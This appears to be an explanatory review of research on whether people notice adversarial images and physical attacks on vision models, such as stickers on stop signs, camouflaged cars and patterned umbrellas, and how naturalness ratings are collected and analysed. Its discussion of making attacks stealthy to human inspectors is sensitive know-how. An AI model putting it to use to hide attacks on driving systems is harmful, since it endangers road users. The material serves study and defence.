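# How natural adversarial images look to people, and how context changes it

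## What does it mean for an adversarial image to look natural?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that a computer vision model misclassifies it while people still see what it shows. Computer vision models learn to name what a photograph contains from large collections of labelled photographs, and cars, phones and content filters rely on them. Researchers first reported in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could change a model's answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that most convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, still have this weakness.

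Most research on adversarial images is about the models, but a smaller body of work covers whether people notice the alteration and whether the result looks odd to them.

### Digital and physical attacks

Most introductions to the subject repeat an example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A model labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint, carefully computed pattern of noise, the same model labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The review *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the same figures. The two pictures look identical to a person. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that the noise is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, so an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store it. This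 is a digital attack, meaning one that changes the pixels of an image file.

A physical attack changes an object, real or simulated, before a camera captures it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The model they attacked classified it as a "Speed Limit 45" sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. Other physical attacks, usually called camouflage, cover most or all of an object, often a car, with a pattern.

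A self-driving car that misreads a stop sign in one camera frame may still stop. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang (2023) tested representative earlier stop-sign attacks and found that none had any effect on the driving system as a whole, though a redesigned attack raised the rate of violations by around 70%.

Noise like that added to the panda picture would be useless on a street. The attacker does not control the camera, so one fixed pattern has to work as a car approaches the sign from changing distances and angles, and as sun and weather shift the sign's colours. The pattern cannot be too faint for the camera to register, and a printer reproduces only some colours, and those imperfectly. The attacker can also mark only the surface of the object, while digital noise can cover the whole picture, including the background. All these constraints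 favour bold marks. *Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for painted cars, where designers who want a pattern to work in more situations usually loosen the limits on its visibility and end up with exaggerated features that people spot easily.

Because hiding the marks is hard, many attackers try to make them look like something ordinary. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers to resemble graffiti, which they expected passers-by to see and ignore. Researchers often claim that an attack looks natural without testing it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that stressed how natural or stealthy their attack was, 11 of which contained no experiment to support the claim.

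### Four properties behind one word

Papers use "imperceptible", "natural", "stealthy" and "inconspicuous" almost interchangeably. At least four different properties lie behind these words:

- correct naming: people still say what the object is;
- imperceptibility: people cannot tell the altered image from an unaltered one;
- naturalness: the image or object looks to people like something they would ordinarily see;
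- noticeability: how likely people are to become aware of the attack while doing something else.

An image can be visibly altered and still keep its correct name. Elsayed and colleagues added noise of up to 32 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, which is enough for people to see but too little to turn a cat into a dog for anyone with time to look. They consider it a common misunderstanding that adversarial images must be imperceptible by definition. When they flashed the pictures for about a fifteenth of a second, however, the noise did push people towards the wrong animal. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later removed the time limit and used changes as small as two steps. People saw two versions of one picture and chose which looked more like a cat, for example. Their choices matched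 the models' outputs slightly more often than expected by chance. Noise that casual viewers dismiss as an imaging fault can therefore still influence a forced choice without changing what anyone would call the picture.

People also fail to name some adversarial images correctly. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes earlier "fooling images", which people cannot recognise as anything but which a network labels with high confidence. The definition used here excludes them because there is nothing for people to see correctly. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes attacks designed to make a model detect a traffic sign where people see none. In its user study, with 121 participants, 68% called one such image a STOP sign, apparently because it contained the word "STOP". If most people agree with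 the model, it is hard to say that the model has been fooled. Participants rated naturalness separately, by whether the image was "likely to appear in daily life", a wording that avoids hinting at tampering.

Images that look more natural don't always get higher scores for how often people correctly name what they show. In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), 106 people looked at simulated cars in several camouflages. They chose what they saw from eight answers, including "I cannot tell what it is", and separately scored how natural the camouflage looked. Two older camouflages, MeshAdv and UPC, had similar naturalness scores (43.4% and 40.6%), but people named the car correctly more often with MeshAdv (36.6%) than with UPC (27.4%).

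Naturalness is most often confused with imperceptibility. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) introduced an attack that makes changes of any size but gives them a natural style. Shown one image at a time and asked whether it was "natural and realistic", people said yes 80.7% of the time for this attack, 77.3% for small pixel noise and 19.0% for an adversarial patch, which is an undisguised block of pattern. Large changes can therefore look as natural as small ones when the original is not there for comparison. The raters saw only adversarial images, so it is unknown how close 80.7% is to the score a real photograph would get. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) did include real images when it tested an attack that imitates ordinary damage to a traffic sign. In that study, 32 people rated real signs alongside the altered ones, and the altered signs scored close to the real ones even though the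 wear was plainly visible.

In a clean baseline, people rate unaltered images of the same sort in the same way. This comparison is necessary because people also suspect some unaltered images of being altered. In the user study of *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight participants judged unaltered images to be original in 91.5% of trials, so even a perfect attack should not be expected to reach 100%.

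Imperceptibility is also a matter of degree, and it depends on the viewer's task. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that handle both images and text, people who knew they were looking for noise flagged 42% of the altered images at the stronger of two settings and 27.4% at the weaker one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that whether people notice a change depends on how long they have to look and how much they want to find one. They also warn against measuring imperceptibility by comparing pixel values, because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes most of those values but hardly anyone would notice.

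Whether a pattern looks suspicious depends more on whether the viewer has an innocent explanation for it than on how much it stands out. Xie and colleagues contrast two kinds of decorated car. Manufacturers wrap test cars in dizzying patterns to hide a new design, so anyone who sees the wrap knows there is something to hide. An *itasha*, a car covered in large cartoon characters, attracts just as much attention, but people take it for its owner's taste. Models still recognize both as cars. The human reactions described here are the researchers' own illustration, not survey results.

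Noticeability is different again, since it concerns people who are paying attention to something else. The attack in *FlyTrap* (2025) uses a patterned umbrella to mislead cameras that follow a person. *FlyTrap* showed 200 people a video of a crowd on a dry day, and 116 did not notice anyone with an umbrella. Another 65 noticed but paid little attention, and 19 paid special attention. An umbrella on a dry day is a little odd, so the attack often went unnoticed without being fully natural. *FlyTrap* used separate questions to measure whether the umbrella drew attention, whether carrying it seemed unusual and whether its pattern looked suspicious.

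Psychologists call the general effect inattentional blindness. People miss plainly visible things while they attend to something else. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* cites a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, even though it was perceptible. But people who say they noticed nothing may still have seen something. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, briefly showed an unexpected red line to people who were busy comparing the arms of a cross. Of those who then denied noticing anything unusual, 63.6% still correctly answered which side it had been on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People are cautious about claiming to have noticed something, so a study that relies on a yes-or-no question may overstate how many saw nothing.

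People can also notice the mark without realizing it is an attack. In *Avara* (2024), Ma, Zhang and colleagues put people in a simulated self-driving car that passed a tampered stop sign. One participant saw the shadow that formed the attack and thought it looked normal.

### A formal definition

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier work described these requirements only loosely, and proposed an experimentally testable definition for "unrestricted" adversarial examples. Older digital attacks limit pixel changes, for instance by letting each pixel value move by only a few steps. An unrestricted attack has no such limit and may recolour a whole wall in the picture, on the assumption that this will look natural because walls come in many colours. Without the limit, the change is not guaranteed to stay hidden, and only human viewers can judge whether it does.

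The definition starts from an original image x with exactly one correct label, which the model f gets right. The attack turns x into x′. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. Semantic preservation: the label that people most often give to x′ is the one they most often give to x.
2. Attack success: the model's answer f(x′) differs from that label.
3. Δ-imperceptibility: when people rate how modified the images look, the average for altered images and the average for originals differ by no more than a tolerance Δ, or |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ.

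In their experiments, the ratings R run from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and Δ is 0.2, a twentieth of the scale. Because of the assumption about the original image, an attack does not count as a success if the model had already misclassified the picture, or if the picture shows two things and the attack only moves the model from one valid label to the other.

The third condition compares altered images with their source distribution, the collection the originals came from, rather than with an ideal of photorealism. Fazlija and colleagues used ImageNet, a large research collection with many older photographs, some of them low in resolution or strangely lit. People do not find such photographs fully convincing even when they are unaltered. In one experiment, the real images averaged only 0.92, far short of +2, so they would fail if judged against an ideal of photorealism.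 The third condition instead allows for an altered image that may be as grainy as other images in the collection. It also extends to cartoons or virtual-reality scenes, which were never photorealistic. An imperceptibly altered image can therefore look unnatural if the original did.

The wording creates two limits. The third condition concerns averages, so an attack could pass with a few glaring failures if people rated its other images highly enough. The ratings also concern modification of the image, which fits digital attacks better than physical ones, because a photograph of a stop sign with stickers on it is itself unmodified. For physical attacks, it is more useful to ask whether the object looks like something people would expect to see.

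### Environmental and semantic context

What people expect to see depends on context. Environmental context means the conditions in which they see an object (viewing angle, distance, light and background). Semantic context means what a pattern means and how well it fits the object or scene it appears on. Li and colleagues varied both in their Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset, which contains 2,688 simulated car images with human ratings.

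Suppose somebody paints leaves on a car. The environmental context includes whether the car is in front of a hedge and whether it is ten metres away at dusk, while the semantic context includes whether people think leaves are a reasonable thing to paint on a car. Eykholt and colleagues relied on semantic context when they imitated graffiti, since vandals do mark road signs. They also fooled a model with a sticker on a microwave oven, where street vandalism would be a less plausible explanation. Whether something seems reasonable can also depend on the scene, as with the *FlyTrap* umbrella, which would look ordinary in the rain.

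### Why human judgement matters for security

People help defend against adversarial images. Li and colleagues note that people can easily identify and remove a conspicuous physical attack. A car with Level 3 automation does most of the driving, but the driver must be ready to take over, so a driver who recognises a tampered sign may be able to stop the car when the software does not.

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that hiding an attack matters as much as researchers assume. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need undetectable changes, and found no compelling case. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match past an automatic copyright filter needs only a watchable picture, because the viewers also want the stream to stay up. An attacker trying to get past face recognition with guards nearby needs a face that looks real, but it need not resemble the attacker's own. Someone who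 wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

Gilmer and colleagues' argument is strong against imperceptibility as a strict requirement, but much weaker against naturalness. They grant that a less detectable attack may go unnoticed for longer and be easier to deny. A fallen sign is obvious to the next person who passes, while one that just looks dirty or scribbled on may stay up. Defenders therefore need to know which attacks people will miss, and under what conditions. Li and colleagues warn that the same physical attack can be stealthier in some conditions than in others, so an inspector who checks a car or a sign from one position, in one light, may misjudge how noticeable an attack is.

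## How are people's ratings of naturalness collected, and how reliable are they?

Researchers now more often describe their physical attacks as natural or stealthy, but few have checked this with human viewers. In Li and colleagues' survey of 48 attack papers, 7 of the 22 papers from before 2020 made such a claim, compared with 13 of the 26 from 2020 onwards. Only 5 of the 20 papers that made the claim reported experiments with people. The survey's count of 11 papers with no experiment may be slightly too low, because *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, lists no test for 14 of the 20. One other paper used computed measures of image similarity instead of human viewers.

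Four of the five human experiments were about naturalness. The exception was *MeshAdv* (2018), which introduced an attack that alters the shape or surface colours of a three-dimensional object. 49 crowd workers saw each image for two seconds, then chose between the object's correct name and the name the attacker wanted the model to give. They chose correctly in 99.29% of trials, so people could still recognise the objects. This is weak evidence that the objects looked natural, because even a badly dented aeroplane looks more like an aeroplane than a bicycle.

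### Ways of asking people

The simplest method is to ask people whether an image looks natural, yes or no. *Adversarial Camouflage*, which introduced the AdvCam attack, used this method to collect 1,953 judgements from 130 crowd workers, or about 15 per worker. The answers are quick to collect and easy to summarise as the percentage of viewers who said yes, but they don't measure how natural an image looks. An image that everyone finds barely acceptable gets 100%, the same as a flawless photograph.

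Viewers also decide for themselves how odd an image must look before they answer no. If they are lenient, every score goes up, and nobody can detect this without ratings of clean images for comparison. The workers judged only digital images, although the attack is mainly meant to work on printed patterns and real objects, so their answers do not show how natural a printed AdvCam pattern looks on a street sign.

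A numerical scale records how natural an image looks. In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (DAS), participants scored four car camouflages from 1 to 10. However, the paper reports the results as the percentage of participants who found each camouflage natural-looking, which was 60.4% for the new one. That is 64 of the 106 people, and the other three percentages also match whole numbers of people, so the researchers probably counted everyone whose score was above some cut-off. The paper gives no cut-off, and moving it from 5 to 7 could change the percentages a good deal and perhaps the order of the attacks. Participants also did not score a plain car for comparison.

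*CNCA* (2024) made fuller use of a rating scale. Participants scored car camouflages from 1 ("not natural at all") to 5 ("very natural"), with a normal car as a control and the same camera positions for every pattern. In a separate test with a yellow and black graffiti pattern, the researchers loosened a limit on the attack step by step. The average score was 4.79 at the tightest setting, 3.54 and 3.33 at the next two, and 1.71 with no limit. A yes-or-no question might have shown the overall fall, but it would have described the intermediate patterns poorly.

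Ranking avoids the problem of what a "3" means, because people only have to put items in order. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, 2021) used ranking to study patches that hide a person from a detector when printed on a shirt. An image generator produced the patches so that they resembled things such as animals. Ten people ranked five of them by naturalness, and the patches that fooled the detector better tended to rank lower. Ranking suited this question, but one patch must come first even if all five look absurd. Ranks also don't show how much more natural one patch looks than the next, and they can't be compared between studies.

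Li and colleagues' list describes Hu's study by its ranking, but the ranking was only a side test. In the main surveys, people voted for every image that looked natural to them. One group of 24 saw three new patches and 12 older ones. Another 24 saw six new patches mixed with six real images. All of them voted for a real picture of a dog, while 62.5% voted for one of the generated patches. The survey of attack papers includes one more comparison with real images, for patches called TnTs. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) later mixed three generated images of cats with three real ones.

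Including real images gives the scores a reference point, which makes this the most informative of these methods. But people in these patch studies mostly judged the picture by itself, and a convincing dog may still look strange on a stop sign. Participants in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* did judge whole traffic signs, in unlabelled groups of one real sign and three attacked ones. However, they could look for differences between the images in each group, so their scores may partly reflect imperceptibility.

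Small differences in method can change the result for the same attack. In Hu's own surveys, the patches shown in the results table got between 62.5% and 75% of the votes. In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), where people again voted "natural" or "unnatural", Hu's method got 14.03%. Those voters had first seen examples of what the researchers considered naturalistic patches, which may have set a higher standard. For *AdvART* (2023), 20 people scored patches from 0 to 100%, and those labelled "NAP", the usual abbreviation for Hu's method, averaged 47.75%. That score combined naturalness with the absence of conspicuous patterns. The surveys may also have used different patches.

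In all three papers, the researchers' own patches beat the rival attacks. This could be progress, but each team also chose the question and the examples of its rivals' work. A fair comparison needs a single procedure for all attacks, preferably run by people who did not design any of them.

### The PAN images

Li and colleagues built PAN to provide such a procedure for attacks on cars. They made the images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where they could keep the car, the street and the camera the same and change only the pattern. Each image shows the car in one of seven conditions:

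- Clean: a car with no added pattern.
- Painting: a harmless picture on the car, such as a cat, a flower, Pikachu or Hello Kitty.
- CAMOU: a computed pattern that covers the vehicle, introduced in *CAMOU*. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, call textures of this kind noisy or mosaic-like.
- MeshAdv: changes to the shape or surface colours of the object. The researchers who designed the attack considered the changes barely noticeable.
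- AdvCam: a pattern in a borrowed visual style. The original examples imitated stains, snow and wood grain, while the PAN versions use pictures such as a smiley face or a dog.
- UPC: a pattern that stays close to a natural picture, so that Huang and colleagues could pass it off as a car painting. The designers of DAS objected that one version plainly contains a bird's head.
- DAS: a picture such as a smiley-face sticker, altered in a way that preserves its outlines.

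The painted cars are a useful second baseline because a car with a large cartoon on it may look odd even if nobody has altered the cartoon to fool a model. If painted and attacked cars scored equally badly, the likely reason would be that people dislike pictures on cars. If the attacked cars scored lower, the distortions that the attack adds to the picture would probably be responsible.

Each of the seven conditions appears in the same 384 views, giving 2,688 images. The views combine two backgrounds (a crossroads and a parking lot), day and night, eight directions around the car, four camera elevations and three distances (5, 8 and 10 metres). The main paper swaps the names of the two camera angles, but the values in the supplement show which is which.

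Each attack has ten versions. For CAMOU and MeshAdv, Li and colleagues computed one pattern against each of ten vision models. For UPC they used ten pictures, and for DAS and AdvCam they combined five pictures with two models. Each view appears only once per condition, so the 384 views are split among the ten versions, with about 38 images for each. PAN is therefore better suited to comparing attacks than to comparing versions of a single attack.

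The attacks in PAN are re-creations. Li and colleagues retrained CAMOU and UPC in the simulator, and they replaced the original UPC and AdvCam pictures, which were not available, with similar ones from the internet. A low score for UPC therefore applies to their version of the attack.

A simulated car may also look slightly artificial even without an adversarial pattern. To see how well results carry over to photographs, Li and colleagues made a smaller collection called PAN-phys. They printed the patterns on paper, stuck them on a toy car and photographed it with a phone against three backgrounds in their laboratory. Combining these backgrounds with seven conditions, eight directions and three camera elevations gave 504 photographs, which people rated in the same way as the simulated images. The light, the lens and the creases in the paper are real, but none of the photographs shows a full-sized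 car or a street.

### How people rated the images

Li and colleagues recruited 126 people on campus, 57 women and 69 men, and paid each $15. Their average age was 22.2 years (SD 3.3). None was familiar with experiments on image quality. They sat in a dimly lit room about 70 cm from a 16-inch screen.

Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded where the person looked. The screen then went dark, and the person rated the image by pressing a key from 1 to 5. Separating the two steps stopped people from looking for a rating scale while the tracker was running. The researchers chose 2.5 seconds after a pilot study because it gave people enough time to look over the image while limiting fatigue.

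After a warm-up with 40 images, each person rated 320 images in eight sessions of 40, with a break of at least 20 seconds between sessions. The whole experiment took no more than 35 minutes. Nobody rated the same image twice in the main sessions, and the researchers distributed the images so that each got the same number of ratings:

126 people × 320 images = 40,320 ratings

40,320 ratings ÷ 2,688 images = 15 ratings per image

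The mean opinion score (MOS) of an image is the average of the ratings left after the researchers removed some of them. Five of the seven conditions are attacks, so about 70% of the cars that people saw carried an adversarial pattern. That is far more than on an ordinary street, and seeing so many may make people more tolerant of strange cars or more suspicious of all cars. PAN cannot show which, but all the attacks appeared in the same mixture, so comparing them within PAN is still fairer than comparing them across separate studies.

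### What the ratings measure

The instructions are a more serious problem. Li and colleagues asked people to rate whether the picture was "natural and beautiful in physical world setting", but the two qualities don't always go together. A rusty van with a dented door looks natural, though few people would call it beautiful. A car with an elaborate hand-painted landscape might be beautiful and still look very unusual on the road.

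The labels on the scale probably made this worse. They were "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent", which are standard for rating picture quality. Someone who sees an ordinary car in a gloomy, badly framed image could reasonably rate it 2. A low score could therefore mean that the car looked tampered with, the pattern was ugly or the picture was dull. The scale in *CNCA* was less ambiguous because both end labels included the word "natural".

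In interviews after Li and colleagues' experiment, two participants said they sometimes found two neighbouring ratings equally suitable, and three described developing a vague criterion for each level. People normally work out their own standards when they use a rating scale, but differences in those standards add disagreement unrelated to the images.

### How well the raters agreed

A common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation. Ratings vary partly because some images really do look more natural than others, and partly because people disagree about the same image. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from the images:

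intraclass correlation = variation between images ÷ (variation between images + variation within images)

The measure of agreement would be 1 if everyone gave the same rating to the same image, and about 0 if the ratings had nothing to do with the images. In PAN it was 0.22 before the last round of cleaning and 0.34 afterwards. If these figures describe single ratings, as such figures usually do, about a fifth of the variation before that round came from the images, and the rest came from differences between raters and from chance.

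This looks worse than it is, because an average is more reliable than a single rating. A standard formula estimates how closely the averages from two separate panels of k raters would correlate:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 15 raters and an intraclass correlation of r = 0.22, the result is 3.3 ÷ 4.08, or about 0.81. So if a similar group of students repeated the experiment, the images would probably rank in roughly the same order, even without cleaning the ratings.

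To clean the data, Li and colleagues first removed three people who had given the same score to more than 80% of their images, which suggests that they were not paying attention. They then removed the 6.54% of data from the workers with the lowest rank correlations, which measure how closely the order of a person's ratings matches everyone else's. Later they removed another 9.36% that fitted poorly with the rest, which raised the intraclass correlation from 0.22 to 0.34. At least ten ratings per image remained.

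That rise is not independent evidence that the data got better, because removing the ratings that fit worst would make the rest agree more even if all the ratings were random. For example, if five people rate an image 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5 and a researcher removes the 5, the other four agree more closely and the average falls from 3.0 to 2.5. This happens whether the fifth person pressed the wrong key or sincerely thought the car looked fine.

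Raters who disagree with the majority may be especially important for security. Someone who gives an attacked car a 5 for naturalness is the kind of person who would walk past it without reporting it. If one in ten people doesn't find a pattern strange, a cleaned average may hide them.

Li and colleagues compare their improvement with a similar one for *KonIQ-10k* (2018), a collection of 10,073 photographs with quality ratings. But the improvement described there, from 0.37 to 0.5 in earlier work, came from giving raters test questions and keeping those who got at least 70% right. Such screening can catch careless raters without using their opinions of the images under study. PAN could have done something similar by repeating a few images and checking whether people rated them similarly both times.

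### How precise one score is

Even attentive raters leave some uncertainty in the average. Suppose that 15 people rate one image as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The ratings add up to 45, so the MOS is 45 ÷ 15 = 3.0. To find the margin of error, take each rating's distance from 3.0 and square it. The squares add up to 16. Dividing by 14, one less than the number of raters, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.07. Dividing this by the square root of 15 gives a standard error of 0.28. For 15 ratings, the usual 95% margin is 2.14 times the standard error:

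MOS = 3.0 ± 0.59, or roughly 2.4 to 3.6

If only ten ratings with the same spread remained after cleaning, the margin would grow to about ±0.76, so a new group of raters could easily reverse the order of two images that scored 2.8 and 3.2. Averages over a whole condition are much more certain because each uses hundreds of images. The difference between PAN's clean cars, at 3.93, and its best-rated attack, at 2.77, is too large to be explained by chance differences between raters.

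Hoßfeld (2018), in *Confidence Interval Estimators for MOS Values*, points out that when the MOS is near either end of the scale, the usual confidence interval can extend past it. If 14 people give an image a 5 and one gives it a 4, the MOS is 4.93 and the margin is 0.14, so the interval runs up to 5.08, above the maximum score of 5. Hoßfeld recommends a more cautious method that keeps the interval within the scale.

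More raters would help, though with diminishing returns. *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity* (2020) found that, for ratings of speech quality, the full width of the interval fell below 0.4 with more than 60 votes, compared with 1.18 in the invented example. PAN has many images with few ratings each. This works for studying how light or distance affects naturalness in general, but much less well for certifying that one particular image looks natural.

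### Whose judgement the scores represent

The margin of error covers only chance differences between similar raters. If Li and colleagues had recruited ten times as many students on the same campus, the margins would have shrunk, but the scores would still have represented only young people at a university. Students who grew up with Pikachu may accept it on a car more readily than older people would. People who drive for a living, or who live where decorated vehicles are common, may also differ in what they think belongs on the road. The researchers report their participants' age and sex, but not whether they drove.

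Other studies have similar limits. The 32 participants in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* were aged 23 to 35, and 24 were men. *AdvART* had 20 participants aged 19 to 59, too few to show whether older and younger viewers disagreed.

Li and colleagues also propose a short version of their procedure for testing new attacks. Researchers would show ten views of each pattern, all by day at a crossroads from five metres away, and collect ratings on the same five-point scale. In a trial, 11 people rated 70 images in about five minutes. Fixing the views would make it harder for researchers to show only flattering pictures of their own attack. These ten views were the smallest set that preserved the differences between attacks in PAN. However, they combine five directions with the two steepest camera elevations, 67.5° and 90°, and a pedestrian or another driver would rarely see a car from so high above.

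## Do people take adversarial images for unmodified ones?

None of the attacks in PAN came close to looking like an ordinary car. Li and colleagues give these scores for the seven conditions, on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Condition | MOS | Points below clean cars |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.93 | – |
| Painting (no attack) | 2.85 | 1.08 |
| MeshAdv | 2.77 | 1.16 |
| UPC | 2.48 | 1.45 |
| AdvCam | 2.44 | 1.49 |
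| DAS | 2.30 | 1.63 |
| CAMOU | 2.13 | 1.80 |

Each score appears under one example image from its condition, and the text confirms only the clean and MeshAdv scores as averages for the whole condition. The others are probably averages too, since the text also puts UPC slightly ahead of AdvCam. Li and colleagues found statistically significant differences among the seven conditions.

DAS did much worse in PAN than in its designers' own test. In that test, DAS looked natural to more people than MeshAdv or UPC did, but in PAN it scored below both. PAN used re-creations of the attacks, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, they show that an attack's lead in its designers' own study may not appear in another study.

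### What the painted cars show

A harmless picture of a cat or a flower on a car lowered the average by 1.08 points, almost as much as MeshAdv did. The closest comparison is with UPC, because Li and colleagues used the same ten pictures for the painted cars and for UPC. UPC's distortion of the pictures lowered the average by a further 0.37 points, so about three quarters of UPC's total drop comes from having a picture on the car at all.

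PAN may overstate how much decoration lowers naturalness ratings, because the instructions asked about beauty as well as naturalness. Some participants also commented on the strange way Pikachu was attached, so a professional paint job might have scored better.

A low score in PAN is therefore weak evidence that people would suspect an attack. The painted cars contained no attack and still scored 2.85, and nobody had to say whether a car had been tampered with. To find out whether people take an adversarial image for an unmodified one, researchers have to ask them directly whether it was modified. Fazlija and colleagues did this with photographs in *SCOOTER* (revised 2026).

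### How SCOOTER tested six attacks

Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. The altered images differed a good deal in appearance:

- SemAdv shifts the colours of the whole image, and often left it slightly grey.
- cAdv recolours selected regions, and left distinct patches of colour.
- NCF gives each region colours taken from realistic scenes, but often put a strong tint over the entire picture. One green lizard came out red.
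- DiffAttack (DA) mostly changes edges in the background. It often produced unrealistically smooth textures or damaged any writing in the picture.
- AdvPP slightly sharpens edges and deforms things in the background.
- ACA makes a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original, often with an abstract-looking main object.

Each attack had its own group of 50 to 74 online participants, 346 people in total. Every participant rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, in random order, which gave 17,300 ratings of each kind. Ratings ran from −2 to +2, with higher ratings for images that looked more real and 0 for "unsure". Participants did not necessarily see both versions of the same picture, so they usually judged each image without the original for comparison.

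The photographs came from a pool of 2,966 ImageNet pictures. Fazlija and colleagues had gone through these by hand to remove any with watermarks, filters, coloured frames or other visible editing. Otherwise, people could have correctly rated a "real" image as modified.

Participants also had to pass three checks:

1. Colour vision: they had to read five images of the kind opticians use, in which coloured dots form a digit or nothing at all. One mistake disqualified them.
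2. Comprehension: they saw six pairs of photographs and had to pick out the edited one in at least five. Fazlija and colleagues made the edits by hand with ordinary photo software, so that nobody could practise on a particular attack.
3. Attention: among the 100 images were three badly corrupted pictures, which any attentive person would call modified, and three pictures with a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Anyone who failed two of these six was excluded.

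Of the 128 people invited to the SemAdv experiment, 17 failed the colour check, 16 failed the comprehension check and 5 failed the attention check. Another 16 left early or had technical problems, so 74 remained. Many of those who failed the colour check never chose the answer "I don't see a digit", so some were probably careless rather than colour-blind.

Such strict screening could leave only people who are unusually good at spotting edits. Fazlija and colleagues examined this in the cAdv experiment, where they let seven people continue after getting only four of the six pairs right. Including them moved the average for altered images from −1.674 to −1.650 and for real ones from 0.919 to 0.890. These changes are tiny, but people who did even worse never reached the main task.

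The instructions probably had a larger effect. The study's advertisement included the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and participants could join a leaderboard for accuracy. The examples they saw beforehand included odd colours, greyed images and sharpened edges, which several of the attacks produce. SCOOTER therefore measures how well people detect modified images when they are looking for them and know roughly what to look for.

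### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose real photographs average 0.9 in such a study and altered ones average 0.6. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising a difference this large would be if the true averages were equal. If it would be very surprising (by convention, a p-value below 0.05), researchers conclude that people can tell the images apart. A higher p-value does not show that they cannot.

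Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain why this is a mistake. A non-significant result can mean there is no difference worth caring about, but it can also mean the study was too small or the ratings too variable to detect one. This mistake favors poor studies of adversarial images, because almost any attack would look imperceptible if researchers asked only five people about it.

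Researchers commonly mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the conclusion on such a result. Studies of adversarial images sometimes reason in a similar way. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers tried to identify face images with very faint noise and did no better than chance, which the researchers took as confirmation that the images were indistinguishable. They may be right, since the noise was only 4 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, but a small group with a slight ability to see the noise might also score at chance level.

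No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* argues that some true difference nearly always exists. An equivalence test therefore checks whether the difference is too small to matter. Drug researchers developed such tests to show that a cheaper medicine works as well as an existing one.

The usual method consists of two one-sided tests. Let D be the average rating of real images minus the average rating of altered ones, and let SE be its standard error. With a margin of 0.2, the tests use these two numbers:

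t₁ = (D − 0.2) ÷ SE

t₂ = (D + 0.2) ÷ SE

If t₁ is far enough below zero, the researchers can rule out that real images score at least 0.2 higher. If t₂ is far enough above zero, they can rule out that altered images score at least 0.2 higher. They may call the images equivalent only if they rule out both. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for D lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2.

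Lakens points out that an ordinary test and an equivalence test can together have four outcomes. Here they are for four imaginary attacks:

| D | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.25 to 0.85 | no | no | too little evidence to decide |
| 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | no | yes | imperceptible within the margin |
| 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 | yes | yes | a real difference, but too small to matter |
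| 1.10 | 1.00 to 1.20 | yes | no | people can tell |

If researchers used only the ordinary test, the first attack would pass and the third would fail, although the evidence for the third is much better.

The conclusion depends on the margin. Tomek and colleagues recommend basing it on the size of difference that would matter in practice, and justifying the choice openly. Fazlija and colleagues chose theirs statistically instead. From the participants in each of the three colour experiments, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 and calculated each group's average rating of the real photographs. In the SemAdv experiment, where the results varied most, these averages ranged from 0.748 to 1.114. The furthest was 0.193 from the overall average of 0.921, and they rounded this distance to 0.2 to set the margin.

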